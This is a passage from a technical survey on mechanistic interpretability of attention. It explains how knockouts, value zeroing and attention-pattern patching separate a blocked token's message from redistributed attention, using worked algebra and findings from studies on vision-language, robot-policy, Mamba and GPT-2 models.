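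Hiding the distractors from the text restored roughly 1,090 of the broken answers, nearly half, and spoiled only about 200 correct ones. More than half of the broken answers came from one benchmark about object sizes, but the share restored was between 44% and 54% on all five benchmarks, so the result doesn't depend on that one. Hiding the distractors from everything also restored 92% of the answers that this knockout restored.

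Blocking the last position's direct attention to the distractors gave no net gain, since it fixed about as many answers as it broke. The distractors lowered accuracy indirectly, through the words of the question and the other text after the images, much like the indirect route in the audio-visual models. The last position's attention to the question peaked at layer 14, in the middle of the effective window.

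Counting the spoiled answers was essential to comparing the knockouts. On BLINK, a benchmark of basic visual perception, hiding the distractors from the text restored 49% of the broken answers and spoiled 5% of those that had been right. The third knockout, which stops images from attending to one another and to the text before them, restored 53% but spoiled 46%.

Hiding the distractors from the text in layers 9 to 17 restored 47% of broken answers, compared with 19% in layers 0 to 8 and 7% in layers 18 to 27. Hiding them in all layers restored 57%, so the nine middle layers alone produced about four fifths of the full effect.

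Hiding the distractors from every other position in all layers restored 76%, even though this blocked all access to their content. The remaining 24% is probably due to what the knockout leaves in place, such as the markers around each image and the positions the distractors still occupy. Black images of the same size also lowered accuracy a little, which fits this explanation.

### What a recovered answer shows

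These results are strong evidence that attention from the text positions to the distractors causes many of the errors. They don't show whether the distractors cause errors by taking attention from the relevant image, because the knockout both removes the information passed from the distractors and redistributes the attention they received.

Redistribution seems to have played the smaller part, judging by the attention figures. The question's words gave about 10% to 15% of their attention to images, however many distractors there were. With five distractors, the relevant image got 23% to 39% of that, so the distractors held about 6% to 12% of all the attention from these words. Spreading this share over the remaining sources raises each one by only 6% to 13% of its former weight. For example, if images get 12% in total and the relevant image gets 30% of that, its weight rises from 3.6% to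 about 3.9%, whereas without any distractors it would have been close to 12%. The knockout therefore repaired nearly half of the broken answers while restoring, on average, very little of the lost attention. Despite these averages, the distractors could have held most of the attention in a few heads, and after the first blocked layer the scores themselves may change in the relevant image's favour.

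Huynh and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on questions with distractors, training it to answer as it would without them. Accuracy with five distractors rose from 51.4% to 67.0%, and the question's words attended less to the distractors and more to the relevant image, mainly in layers 9 to 17. This fits the displaced-attention explanation somewhat better, but the drop in attention to the distractors means that the training too reduced their messages.

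*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) compares the two remedies more directly, in 15 models that had to judge whether a letter matched one shown earlier. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads, so that it fell on fewer items, barely helped. Blurring the identity of the distracting letters, while leaving the target and all positions intact, helped more. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the blurring affected every head and the sharpening only three. Still, it shows that performance can recover without any attention returning to the target.

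The reverse error is to rule out competition because accuracy drops after a knockout. If B both competes with A and supplies something useful, the knockout measures only the net effect. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), misspelled words draw attention in Llama-3.1-8B and accuracy falls, which is consistent with competition, yet suppressing attention to those words lowers accuracy further. A misspelled word still carries part of the meaning needed to answer the question.

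The best evidence for displaced attention in these studies comes from Kukreja and colleagues, who split the output of their selected heads into the part from the irrelevant prefix and the part from everything else. The prefix's part had almost no direct effect on the right answer's logit. The loss came from weaker contributions by the question's own words, while some of the heads' attention moved to the prefix. Suppression via redistribution predicts this pattern, although a contribution can also weaken because its effect per unit of attention fell. Much of the loss also disappeared when they used neutral filler of matching length as the comparison, so almost any text in the prefix's place would have caused a good part of it.

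## Separating the removed message from the redistributed attention

When an answer recovers after a knockout, the cause may be the loss of B's message or the extra attention on the other sources. A second intervention, value zeroing, removes the message but leaves the attention weights unchanged. Running both lets researchers measure the two changes separately.

### The algebra of a blocked edge

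Blocking B deletes $e^{s_B}$ from the softmax denominator and leaves the other exponentials as they were. Every remaining weight therefore grows by the same factor, a rescaling known as renormalization:

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1-a_B} \qquad (j \neq B)$$

In the running example, $a_B$ is 0.4, so the factor is $1/0.6 = 1.67$. A's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.167, and the opening token's from 0.5 to 0.833.

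The effect on the head's output is easiest to see with the weighted mean of the remaining values:

$$\bar v = \frac{\sum_{j\neq B} a_j v_j}{1-a_B}$$

Before the knockout, the output is $(1-a_B)\,\bar v + a_B v_B$. Afterwards it is $\bar v$ alone. (These formulas omit the output matrix $W_O$, which acts on every term in the same way.) The knockout therefore changes the output by

$$\Delta_{\text{knockout}} = a_B\,(\bar v - v_B)$$

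Value zeroing sets $v_B$ to zero and keeps all the weights, so it changes the output by

$$\Delta_{\text{zeroing}} = -\,a_B v_B$$

The two differ by $a_B \bar v$, the redistribution term. The head adds this term when B's former attention goes to the other tokens, whose average value vector is $\bar v$.

In the example, $\bar v$ raises answer A's logit by 0.167 × 6 = 1.0 and does nothing for answer B, while $v_B$ raises answer B's logit by 5 and does nothing for answer A. Multiplying by $a_B = 0.4$ gives:

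| Change | Answer A | Answer B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of B's message, $-a_B v_B$ | 0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Redistribution, $a_B \bar v$ | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Knockout, both together | +0.4 | −2.0 | +2.4 |

The logit difference rises from −1.4 to +1.0, a shift of 2.4, but only 0.4 of that comes from A's extra attention. A researcher who attributed the whole shift to A's extra attention would overstate its effect sixfold.

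When B's score rose slightly in the first section, attention taken from A also accounted for a sixth of the effect. The fractions match because neither $\bar v$ nor $v_B$ depends on how much attention B gets, so both terms grow in proportion to $a_B$. Testing a head in which B has little attention therefore makes both terms smaller, but it does not help the knockout isolate redistribution.

### What a rise in A's attention can mean

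The knockout frees only the attention that B had, and A gets only part of it:

$$a'_A - a_A = a_B \times \frac{a_A}{1-a_B}$$

The fraction of B's freed attention that A receives equals A's share of the attention outside B. In the example, A receives a sixth of the freed 0.4, or 0.067. If B had held 1% of the attention, every other weight would have grown by about 1%, and redistribution in that head could hardly explain a large recovery. The estimate for distractor images in the previous section relied on the same limit. Many small gains in different heads can still add up. The limit also applies only to the blocked head, because later layers may compute quite different scores.

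The growth factor depends on B only through its weight, $a_B$. Knocking out an unrelated word with the same weight of 0.4 would have freed exactly as much attention. To claim that B in particular suppresses A, a researcher needs to compare its edge with others of equal weight.

Since all the remaining weights grow by the same factor, their ratios stay fixed. The log-odds check is therefore useless inside the blocked head, because the result is the same whether B's score had reduced A's share of attention or something had lowered A's own score. The ratios can change only in later layers, where the block can alter the queries and keys.

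Attention sinks absorb much of the freed attention. In the example, the opening token receives five sixths of it. Suppose instead that a sink has a weight of 0.90, B has 0.08 and A has 0.02. B gets four times as much attention as A, yet blocking B raises A's weight only to 0.0217. Without the sink, the same scores would give A a weight of 0.2 and B 0.8, and blocking B would raise A's weight to 1.

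It is therefore worth locating the sinks before interpreting a small recovery. They are not always at the start of the text. Su and colleagues report them at delimiters and other words with little meaning, and on background patches in models that process images. Under one rule they describe, a token is a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000.

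A sink with a message of its own can also hide A's gain. Suppose the opening token lowers answer A's logit by 1.2 per unit of attention. It then contributes −0.6 before the knockout, which cancels A's +0.6, and −1.0 afterwards, which cancels A's +1.0. Answer A's logit stays at zero even though A's own contribution has grown by two thirds. The redistribution term combines all the remaining sources, so A's contribution has to be recorded separately.

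### Four combinations of message and attention

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing to measure how much one token contributes to another's representation. The method zeroes a token's value vector in every head of a layer and measures how much the layer's output changes. It leaves the token in the layer's input because removing it would also alter the queries and keys, and so change the attention pattern.

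The paper tested the method on sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the verb "do" was hidden, and "pictures" calls for "do" rather than "does". In BERT, an older language model, value zeroing identified the deciding word better than the other measures of token mixing, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. So value zeroing is a good measure of messages, but by itself it can't detect competition because it doesn't redistribute B's attention.

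A knockout and value zeroing supply two of the four cells in a complete design. The design varies B's message and the other sources' weights independently:

| | Other weights original | Other weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| B's message kept | −1.4 (untouched model) | −1.0 |
| B's message removed | +0.6 (value zeroing) | +1.0 (knockout) |

The numbers are the example's logit differences, A minus B. Moving down either column adds 2.0, the effect of removing B's message. Moving right along either row adds 0.4, the effect of redistributing attention.

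All four cells are easy to construct. The researcher records $a_B$, $v_B$ and $\bar v$ in an untouched run. In later runs, the researcher adds $-a_B v_B$, $a_B \bar v$, or both to the head's output and lets the rest of the model run.

The top right cell is artificial, since its weights add up to 1.4 and no softmax could produce them. But it shows what matters most here, whether A's extra attention would change the answer if B's message stayed. In the example it would not, because B's lead only shrinks from 1.4 to 1.0. Crowding out in this head therefore contributes to answer A's loss but doesn't decide it. If an earlier component had also lowered A's score, the rescaled weights would underestimate how much attention A had lost, because rescaling leaves that lower score in place.

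The two effects add up exactly at the head's output, but not necessarily further on. Later layers normalize the residual stream, apply nonlinear functions to it and compute new attention from it. Even converting logits to probabilities stops the effects from adding up exactly. For example, with two candidate answers, redistribution raises answer A's probability by 7.1 percentage points if B's message is present (from 19.8% to 26.9%) and by 8.5 points if it is absent (from 64.6% to 73.1%).

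Adding the two separate effects can be even more misleading when the measure is accuracy. If B had led by only 0.3, either change alone would have switched the answer, so the sum would count the same switch twice. It's best to report the effect of redistribution both with and without B's message. If the two figures differ a lot, no single number describes how much redistribution contributed.

### What counts as removing a message

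Value zeroing uses a zero vector to represent the absence of a message, which is not a fully neutral choice. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) compares two ways of discarding tokens from a head. The first drops their messages and keeps the remaining weights unchanged, which is value zeroing applied to many tokens at once. The second drops their messages and rescales the remaining weights. It shows that adding the same vector to every value changes the error from the first edit but not from the second.

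Suppose that all three values in the example also raise answer A's logit by 1 per unit of attention. The attention weights add up to one, so this adds exactly 1 to the logit under any pattern. Knocking out B still raises the logit by 0.4, but zeroing B's value now lowers it by 0.4 because it removes B's share of that 1. The redistribution term doubles to 0.8, even though this model behaves exactly like one that adds the constant 1 after the attention step. How the effect divides into message and redistribution can therefore depend on where a model stores a constant.

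One remedy is to replace B's value with an average over many texts. The average includes the shared part, so the replacement removes only what distinguishes B's value from the average. The redistribution term must then use the same average as its reference, so it becomes $a_B(\bar v - v_{\text{avg}})$.

Mudarisov and colleagues also measured how much rescaling matters in language models. At every head, layer and query position, they kept only the tokens with the most attention and counted how many the model needed to keep its loss within 5% of normal:

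| Model | Tokens needed, weights unchanged | Tokens needed, weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 |

The two columns may rest on different passages from the same corpus, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from 226 to 7. Most of the tokens that Gemma-7B seemed to need apparently mattered because they kept the weighted sum at its usual strength. Rescaling doesn't always help. When Mudarisov and colleagues ranked tokens by the size of their messages and allowed a 10% rise in loss, Mistral-7B needed 11 tokens with rescaling and 9 without.

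Leaving the attention weights unscaled can create an apparent effect of competition. In a question-answering test, one relevant fact was buried in about 4,000 tokens of background text. Without rescaling, Gemma-7B needed 760 tokens per head to stay close to its normal performance, up from 64 without the background. With rescaling, it needed 32 in both cases. Under a looser criterion, the number rose from 8 to 32 even with rescaling, so some growth may be real, but most of the twelvefold increase came from leaving the weights unscaled.

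### A robot policy in which masking did less than zeroing

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared the two interventions in π0.5, the robot-control model from the previous section's knockout experiments. The part that chooses movements has 18 layers. It refines random noise into a sequence of 50 actions in ten steps, while attending to camera images, an instruction and a beginning-of-sequence token. That token behaves like a sink. In 12 of the 18 layers, it received more attention than all the image tokens together and more than all the instruction tokens together. In one early layer it received 78% of the attention, and its value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with typical lengths of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.2 for instruction tokens.

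They edited this token in 15 starting situations from simulated kitchen tasks, with the same observation and the same noise in every run. The table gives the median distance between the edited and the original action sequences:

| Edit to the first token | Change in the actions |
|---|---|
| Value set to zero, weights unchanged | 0.238 |
| Token masked, other weights rescaled | 0.036 |
| Value taken from a different observation | 0.003 |

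For scale, two ordinary runs from the same observation but with different noise differed by about 0.33. Masking had a smaller effect than zeroing in all 15 situations.

Zheng and colleagues found evidence against the obvious explanation that the redistributed attention replaced the missing message. Replacement would require $a_B \bar v$ to be close to $a_B v_B$, so that the two parts of the knockout nearly cancel. With the original queries, keys and values held fixed, the first token's message had an average size of 2.96 in the layers' output. Masking should have changed the output by much less than that if rescaling had replaced the message, but it changed the output by 5.67, nearly twice as much as zeroing.

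The redistribution term must therefore have averaged at least 2.7 in size, about as large as the message, without reproducing it. These averages leave out positions where the first token had more than 99.99% of the attention in any head, because the rescaling factor there exceeds 10,000. This excluded only 2.8% of positions overall but about half of those in the early layer mentioned above, so the averages are weak evidence about the most extreme cases.

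The disturbance that was larger at the attention layers had the smaller effect on the final action. Zheng and colleagues leave the reason open. The later layers may be less affected by too much of the usual mixture than by the absence of a signal that is always there. The third row of the table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it: swapping in the token's value from another observation has little effect. Because the size of a change at one head is a poor guide to its effect on the output, a researcher has to run all the cells through the whole model.

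Over 250 attempts at five tasks, the unedited policy succeeded 107 times, the masked policy 116 times and the policy with the zeroed value 140 times. Masking's smaller gain could be chance. Zeroing also helped in a second run on the same tasks (129 successes against 114), where halving the value helped almost as much, and on five reversed tasks (118 against 99). Performance rose most under zeroing, which rescales no attention weights, so it would be wrong to assume here that recovery means redistributed attention.

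Two runs of the same unedited policy gave different results on 7% to 11% of attempts, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. Zheng and colleagues therefore compare each edit only with the baseline from the same run. They report the improvement for a single trained version of the model.

### An empty sink and a broadcasting one

The comparison is easier to interpret in small trained models, because their tasks determine what attention has to do. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trained a single-head model on sequences of 32 random vectors. The correct output was the input itself at some query positions, where attention had to add nothing, and zero at the others, where attention had to cancel the input.

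The model learned to attend to the first token at positions that needed no update. Those positions gave it 99.3% of their attention, compared with 1.2% from the other positions. After multiplication by the output matrix, the first token's value vector was about 125 times smaller than an ordinary token's, so attending to it added very little.

Their second task requires a sink that carries information. A model with two attention layers has to find one particular vector in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it to every position. Both layers learned to give the selected token more than 90% of their attention, as strong a concentration as in the first task. The table shows each model's mean squared error after interventions on its high-attention token, with the two layers of the second model edited separately:

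| Intervention | Empty sink | Broadcast, layer 1 | Broadcast, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Token blocked, other weights rescaled | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |
| Ordinary value from another sequence put in its place | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |

Zeroing the empty sink's message changed nothing, while blocking attention to the sink made the error almost eight times larger. Since the message was close to zero, nearly all the added error came from redistribution. When a token with 99.3% of the attention is removed, the remaining weights grow about 140-fold, and positions that needed no update receive a large one. A researcher who ran only the knockout might conclude that the first token supplies essential information, when it actually absorbs attention harmlessly.

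In the broadcast task, by contrast, zeroing the selected token's value increased the error more than blocking the token did, and in layer 1 rescaling undid most of the increase. Zeroing a value elsewhere in the sequence left the error at about 0.05, so the increase was specific to the selected token.

To find out what the selected token carried, Fesser and colleagues replaced its value with that of the selected token from a different sequence. In layer 2, this moved the model's output close to the correct answer for the other sequence's vector, reducing the error against that answer from 1.914 to 0.230. An ordinary value from the other sequence changed the output by about as much but did not bring it closer to that answer. In layer 1, the same replacement hardly moved the output towards the other sequence's answer, although zeroing had been even more harmful there. Zeroing can therefore show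 that a model depends on a message, but not what the message contains.

They repeated the comparison in pretrained vision transformers and found both kinds of sink. Some sinks had very small values, and zeroing those values hardly affected the final image representations. Removing the attention to those sinks was considerably more disruptive. Other sinks had values of ordinary size, and both edits changed the representations substantially. A value from a sink in another image could largely replace the original, which suggests that these sinks mostly add a constant that does not depend on the image.

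The first token in the robot policy has features of both an empty sink and a broadcasting sink. Its values are small compared with those of image and instruction tokens, as in an empty sink, and values from other observations can replace them, as in the vision models' broadcasting sinks. Zeroing them still has a large effect, so a small value vector does not prove that a token's message is negligible.

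### Attention without the ordinary softmax

How much of a knockout's effect comes from redistribution also depends on the model's design. Some models add an empty option to the softmax. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, add 1 to the denominator:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

The 1 added to the softmax denominator acts like an extra source with a score of zero and no value vector. In two GPT-2 models that differed only in this respect, the first token received 46% of all attention with the ordinary softmax and 4% with the modified one.

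An empty option doesn't remove the confound. Suppose it replaces the opening token in the example, and the exponentials for A and B are 0.2 and 0.8. The denominator is 1 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 2, so A and B again have weights of 0.1 and 0.4, with 0.5 left for the empty option. Blocking B raises A's weight to 0.2/1.2, or 0.167, as before, and the factor is still $1/(1-a_B)$. The empty option does have two advantages. Attention to it certainly adds nothing, whereas a sink token may have a message. It also lets a researcher block every real source at once, which would leave an ordinary softmax undefined.

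Output gating multiplies the head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 for each component. The model usually computes the gate from the vector at the query position. The attention weights still add up to one, and the knockout's effect becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{knockout}} = g \odot a_B(\bar v - v_B)$$

where $g$ is the gate and $\odot$ stands for component-by-component multiplication. Blocking an edge does not alter the gate in the same layer. A nearly closed gate makes both parts of the effect small, even if A's weight rises a lot. Since the gate can pass some components and block others, it can also let B's message through while stopping A's. The researcher should therefore measure both parts after the gate.

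Training with gates also changes the sinks. Fesser and colleagues trained large vision transformers with and without gates. Gating reduced empty sinks from 0.25 per image to none, but increased broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Under a stricter definition, even the ungated model had almost no empty sinks, but the increase in broadcasting sinks remained. In a gated model, attention freed by a knockout is therefore more likely to land on a token that contributes to the output.

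Sigmoid attention has no redistribution because it computes each weight from that source's score alone, $a_j = \sigma(s_j + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a function with values between 0 and 1 and $b$ is an offset. Blocking B leaves all the other weights unchanged, so a knockout and value zeroing have the same effect on the head. B also cannot crowd out A within the head, although an earlier component can still lower A's score.

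ReLU attention, another replacement for the softmax, also scores each source separately, but it divides every weight by the length of the text. Blocking B therefore doesn't change A's weight, but deleting B from a three-token text would raise A's weight by 50%.

Clipped softmax causes the opposite problem. It stretches the ordinary weights slightly and sets any negative results to zero. If the stretched weight is $1.1\,a_j - 0.1$, A starts at 0.01 instead of 0.1. Blocking B raises A's weight more than eightfold, to 0.083, but less than doubles the opening token's weight, from 0.45 to 0.82. The ratio between them changes even though neither score does, so the log-odds check can wrongly suggest that A's score has changed.

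State-space models such as Mamba have no attention softmax. They carry a running summary of the text and update it at each token. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) express the influence of an earlier token on a later one as a single number in a matrix and set chosen entries to zero. The other entries keep their values, so this knockout removes only the chosen messages.

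One study compared Mamba models with GPT-2 on 672 factual statements that all the models completed correctly. Hiding the subject from the last position in the middle-to-late layers lowered the probability of the right answer in every model. Hiding the first token had a strong effect only in GPT-2. This is consistent with much of the first token's importance in GPT-2 coming from its role as an attention sink, though the token may also carry a message.

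Most surprisingly, when Endy and colleagues blocked the last position's access to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They do not explain the rise, but redistributed attention cannot be the cause because Mamba-1 does not redistribute attention.

Tokens in a state-space model can still weaken one another through decay. At each token, the model multiplies its running summary by decay factors that depend on that token. If B stands between A and the query position, B's decay reduces what remains of A. Suppose the tokens between A and the query position multiply A's influence by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and B is responsible for the 0.5. A then retains 0.405 of its influence, compared with 0.81 if B caused no decay. Setting B's entry in the matrix to zero would leave A at 0.405, so the knockout would not reveal this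 suppression.

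## Patching whole attention patterns while keeping the values

A knockout only rescales weights that the head formed while B was in the text. Without B, the head might have formed quite different weights, because an ordinary word in B's place would have taken some attention too, or because B had changed the query. In pattern patching, a researcher saves the attention weights that a head forms on a comparison text and inserts them into the run on the text with B, while keeping that run's value vectors. This changes how much attention each source gets, but not its effect per unit of attention.

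### Moving a row from one text to another

After aligning the two texts token by token, the researcher runs the model on the neutral text and stores the attention weights after the softmax. The researcher then runs the model on the text with B and replaces the chosen head's weights with the stored ones. The head applies them to its values from this second run, and the rest of the model continues as usual.

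In the running example, the neutral word has a score of 0, so the stored row is 0.714 for the opening token, 0.143 for A and 0.143 for the word in B's slot. Applying this row to the values of the text with B raises answer A's logit from 0.6 to 0.857 and lowers answer B's from 2.0 to 0.714. Answer A now has the higher logit, even though B's value, which favours answer B, is unchanged.

The researcher has to copy the whole row, because its weights depend on one another. If we copied only B's weight, 0.143 in place of 0.4, the row would add up to 0.743, A would still have 0.1, and answer A's logit would stay at 0.6, as if B had drawn no attention away from A. Copying only A's weight would make the row add up to 1.043 and give A attention that no other source had lost. This mistake is easy to make. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025), a listing of the patching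 code in a popular interpretability library, has separate functions for a head's whole pattern, a single row and a single cell, and the last copies the cell without adjusting its neighbours. Rescaling the row afterwards doesn't fix the problem, because dividing 0.5, 0.1 and 0.143 by their sum gives 0.673, 0.135 and 0.192, which is not the row that the model forms on either text.

To change only part of a row, it is better to edit the scores and let the softmax rescale the row. Setting B's score to 0 in the example produces exactly the neutral row. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, edits scores this way. For one head, it recomputes the image tokens' scores from the current run's query and the other run's image keys, leaving the text tokens' scores and all the values unchanged.

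How much to patch depends on what is being tested. Patching a single row tests one query position. Patching a head's whole pattern also changes what every other position receives through that head, so it can reveal competition at the words of a question, but it doesn't show which position produces the effect. Patching a single head may change little if many heads contribute to the effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early use of attention weights in this kind of experiment, measured heads both individually and together. It studied gender bias with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". Changing "she" to "he" altered the relative probability of the two continuations. To find how much of this effect ran through attention, the study intervened on the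 weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses three sets of text pairs to choose among 1,152 heads. It patches each head separately on the first set, then patches the best 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to at least 128, together on the second. It tests the final choice once on the third.

In many recent models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so replacing a shared vector changes all of those heads at once. Each query head still has its own pattern, so you can patch patterns one head at a time. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids the sharing problem by replacing each head's output instead. That is a sensible way to find out whether a head matters, but the output combines the pattern with the values, so the result doesn't show which of the two caused an effect.

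### Pattern, value and interaction

The difference between a head's outputs on two texts splits exactly into three terms. Let $a_j$ and $v_j$ be the weights and values on the text with B, and $a'_j$ and $v'_j$ those on the neutral text. The change in output is

$$\Delta o = \sum_j a'_j v'_j - \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Writing each new quantity as the old one plus its change, $a'_j = a_j + (a'_j - a_j)$ and $v'_j = v_j + (v'_j - v_j)$, and multiplying out gives

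$$\Delta o = \underbrace{\sum_j (a'_j-a_j)\,v_j}_{\text{pattern}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j a_j\,(v'_j-v_j)}_{\text{value}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j (a'_j-a_j)(v'_j-v_j)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

As before, the output matrix acts on every term in the same way. Inserting the neutral text's pattern into the run with B adds the pattern term, while inserting the neutral text's values instead adds the value term. Inserting both adds all three terms and reproduces the head's output on the neutral text.

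In the example, B's effect on answer B falls from 5 per unit of attention to 0 when the neutral word takes its place:

| Term | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | +0.257 | −1.286 |
| Value | 0 | −2.0 |
| Interaction | 0 | +1.286 |
| Total change | +0.257 | −2.0 |

All of answer A's gain comes from the pattern. For answer B's loss, the effects of the pattern and the value overlap. Removing B's value deletes its whole message, 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. Lowering its weight from 0.4 to 0.143 deletes 64% of the same message, and the interaction term cancels this double counting. Because the value change alone accounts for all of answer B's fall, it would be wrong to attribute 64% of the fall to the pattern.

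Answer A's column has zeros because A comes before B, so its value is the same in both texts. Suppose A came after B, and its effect per unit of attention was 6 with B in the text and 8 without. Answer A would then gain 0.543 in total, of which 0.257 would come from the pattern, 0.2 from the value and 0.086 from the interaction.

Patching in both directions shows how large the interaction between patterns and values is, since a pattern can have a large effect in one direction and none in the other. Inserting B's row into the neutral run lowers answer A's logit by 0.257, exactly as much as the opposite patch raises it. For answer B, inserting the neutral row into the run with B lowers the logit by 1.286, but inserting B's row into the neutral run adds nothing, because the neutral word's value contributes nothing to that logit for extra attention to amplify.

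The logit difference is as misleading here as it was for knockouts. The pattern patch raises it from −1.4 to +0.143, a shift of 1.543, but only 0.257 of that shift comes from attention returning to A. The other five sixths come from the lower weight on B's own message.

### How the result differs from a knockout's

Under pure crowding out, the patch has a smaller effect than a knockout, because the neutral word still takes some attention. Under score lowering, the order reverses, because A's own score recovers as well, which gives A a weight of 0.4 in the neutral text:

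| Change to the late head | Rise in answer A's logit, crowding out | Rise in answer A's logit, score lowering |
|---|---|---|
| Block B in this head | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Insert the neutral text's row | 0.257 | 1.8 |

The inserted row restores all the attention A lost, whichever mechanism caused the loss, whereas the knockout leaves A's lowered score in place. Pattern patching therefore better measures how much a change of attention in this head weakened answer A.

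Patching the row doesn't identify the cause, because the softmax keeps only the ratios between the exponentials of the scores. Exponentials of 5, 1 and 1 give the neutral row, but so do 20, 4 and 4. In the first case, B attracted attention with a high score. In the second, B's score was no higher than the neutral word's, and something in the text with B lowered the scores of both A and the opening token. Patching the row has the same effect in both cases. The log-odds check can't distinguish them either, so a researcher would have to look at the scores and what produced them.

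### Two circuits where attention and content came apart

Researchers have mostly manipulated attention patterns to find out what a head does, rather than to test for suppression. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studies a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The function's definition lists its arguments, the documentation lists them again one per line, and the model has to predict the next name. The paper analyses a harder version of the task with extra arguments, on which the model predicted the right name in 56% of cases. Two heads in the last layer, called argument movers, copy the name from the definition.

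Head 0.5, in the first layer, looked very important because replacing its output with its output on a text with different argument names changed the logit difference by as much as 1.1. But when Heimersheim and Janiak kept the head's values and made every position attend only to itself, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. So the head mostly transforms whatever is at the current position, and its detailed attention pattern hardly matters, which patching the whole output could not have shown.

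Head 0.4's effect came from its attention pattern. This head gives nearly equal scores to all earlier tokens, and since the weights must add up to one, each source gets less at later positions. With perfectly equal scores, a source would get 0.05 at the 20th position and 0.025 at the 40th. A later head's task depended on which of two documentation lines was more recent. Swapping the position embeddings of the two arguments hardly changed that head's attention, but swapping head 0.4's attention rows at those positions did change it. The model apparently used the dilution of attention by additional tokens, which weakens a source in other settings, as a measure of position.

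A third head, 1.2, comes closer to suppression via redistribution. At a repeated argument in the documentation, it divides its attention among the first token, the earlier occurrence and the current one. An argument in the definition has no earlier occurrence, so the first token gets a larger share. Heimersheim and Janiak varied these shares by hand and found that only the first token's share affected performance, and that this share changed how much the argument movers attended to the repeated name. The head seems to reduce the movers' attention to names that the documentation has already used. The effect is small, since replacing the head's output at the documentation's arguments lowered the logit difference by only 0.12.

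In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They found "correct letter" heads that attend from the last position to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit. To test what guides this attention, they took two questions with different right answers. They combined the last position's query and the letters' keys from the first question with the remaining keys from the second, computed the resulting attention pattern, and inserted it at the last position only. They left the values unchanged and scored the output against the first question's answer.

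This procedure also works when the prompts differ in length. The two questions had different numbers of tokens, so a stored row from one wouldn't have fitted the other. Matching the four letters by role and rerunning the softmax produced a row of the right length that summed to one.

Lieberum and colleagues used the patch to test how many dimensions of the queries and keys the heads need. Keeping only three worked as well as keeping them all. When the labels were random capital letters, the patch recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the heads respond partly to an item's position in the list and partly to the particular letters A to D. When the labels were numbers, the heads apparently stopped contributing. The values at the numbers seemed intact, but attention to them was close to zero.

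These results show that the pattern can determine which letter such a head promotes while the values stay fixed. They don't show that one option suppresses another, since a head that attends to C because C is correct will also attend less to B. Lieberum and colleagues needed a different experiment to learn where the pattern came from. It pointed to earlier heads that read the text of the correct answer and change the query.

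### When more attention to a word means less of it in the answer

Pattern patching changes the weight on B as well as on A. If B's value directly lowers answer A's logit, that logit may rise after the patch only because B's opposing message is weaker. Suppose B subtracts 1 from answer A's logit per unit of attention, as in one of the first section's variants. Answer A's logit then starts at 0.2, and the neutral row raises it to 0.714. Half of this 0.514 gain comes from A's larger message and half from B's smaller one. The pattern term therefore has to be broken down by source before it can count as evidence of redistribution.

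The best-described case of an opposing message is head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) of GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how this head lowers the logits of words that the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers wrongly predict "love". L10H7 responds by attending back to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The more strongly the model predicts the repeated word, the more the head attends to its earlier occurrence.

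McDougall and colleagues tested the two halves of this account separately. To test the messages, they kept only the part of each source word's message that lowers that word's own logit. This preserved 81.1% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. To test the attention, they kept the messages from the 5% of source words that the model was predicting most strongly and replaced the rest with averages. This preserved 95.2%. Both restrictions together preserved 76.9% on ordinary web text, so the account covers most of what the head does beyond a few chosen sentences.

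If a researcher replaced L10H7's pattern in the example sentence with one from a text without "love", the logit of "love" would probably rise. The suppression would still be by message, because the head lowers the logit by writing against "love", not by leaving it too little attention. The more attention the head gives "love", the more strongly it writes against it.

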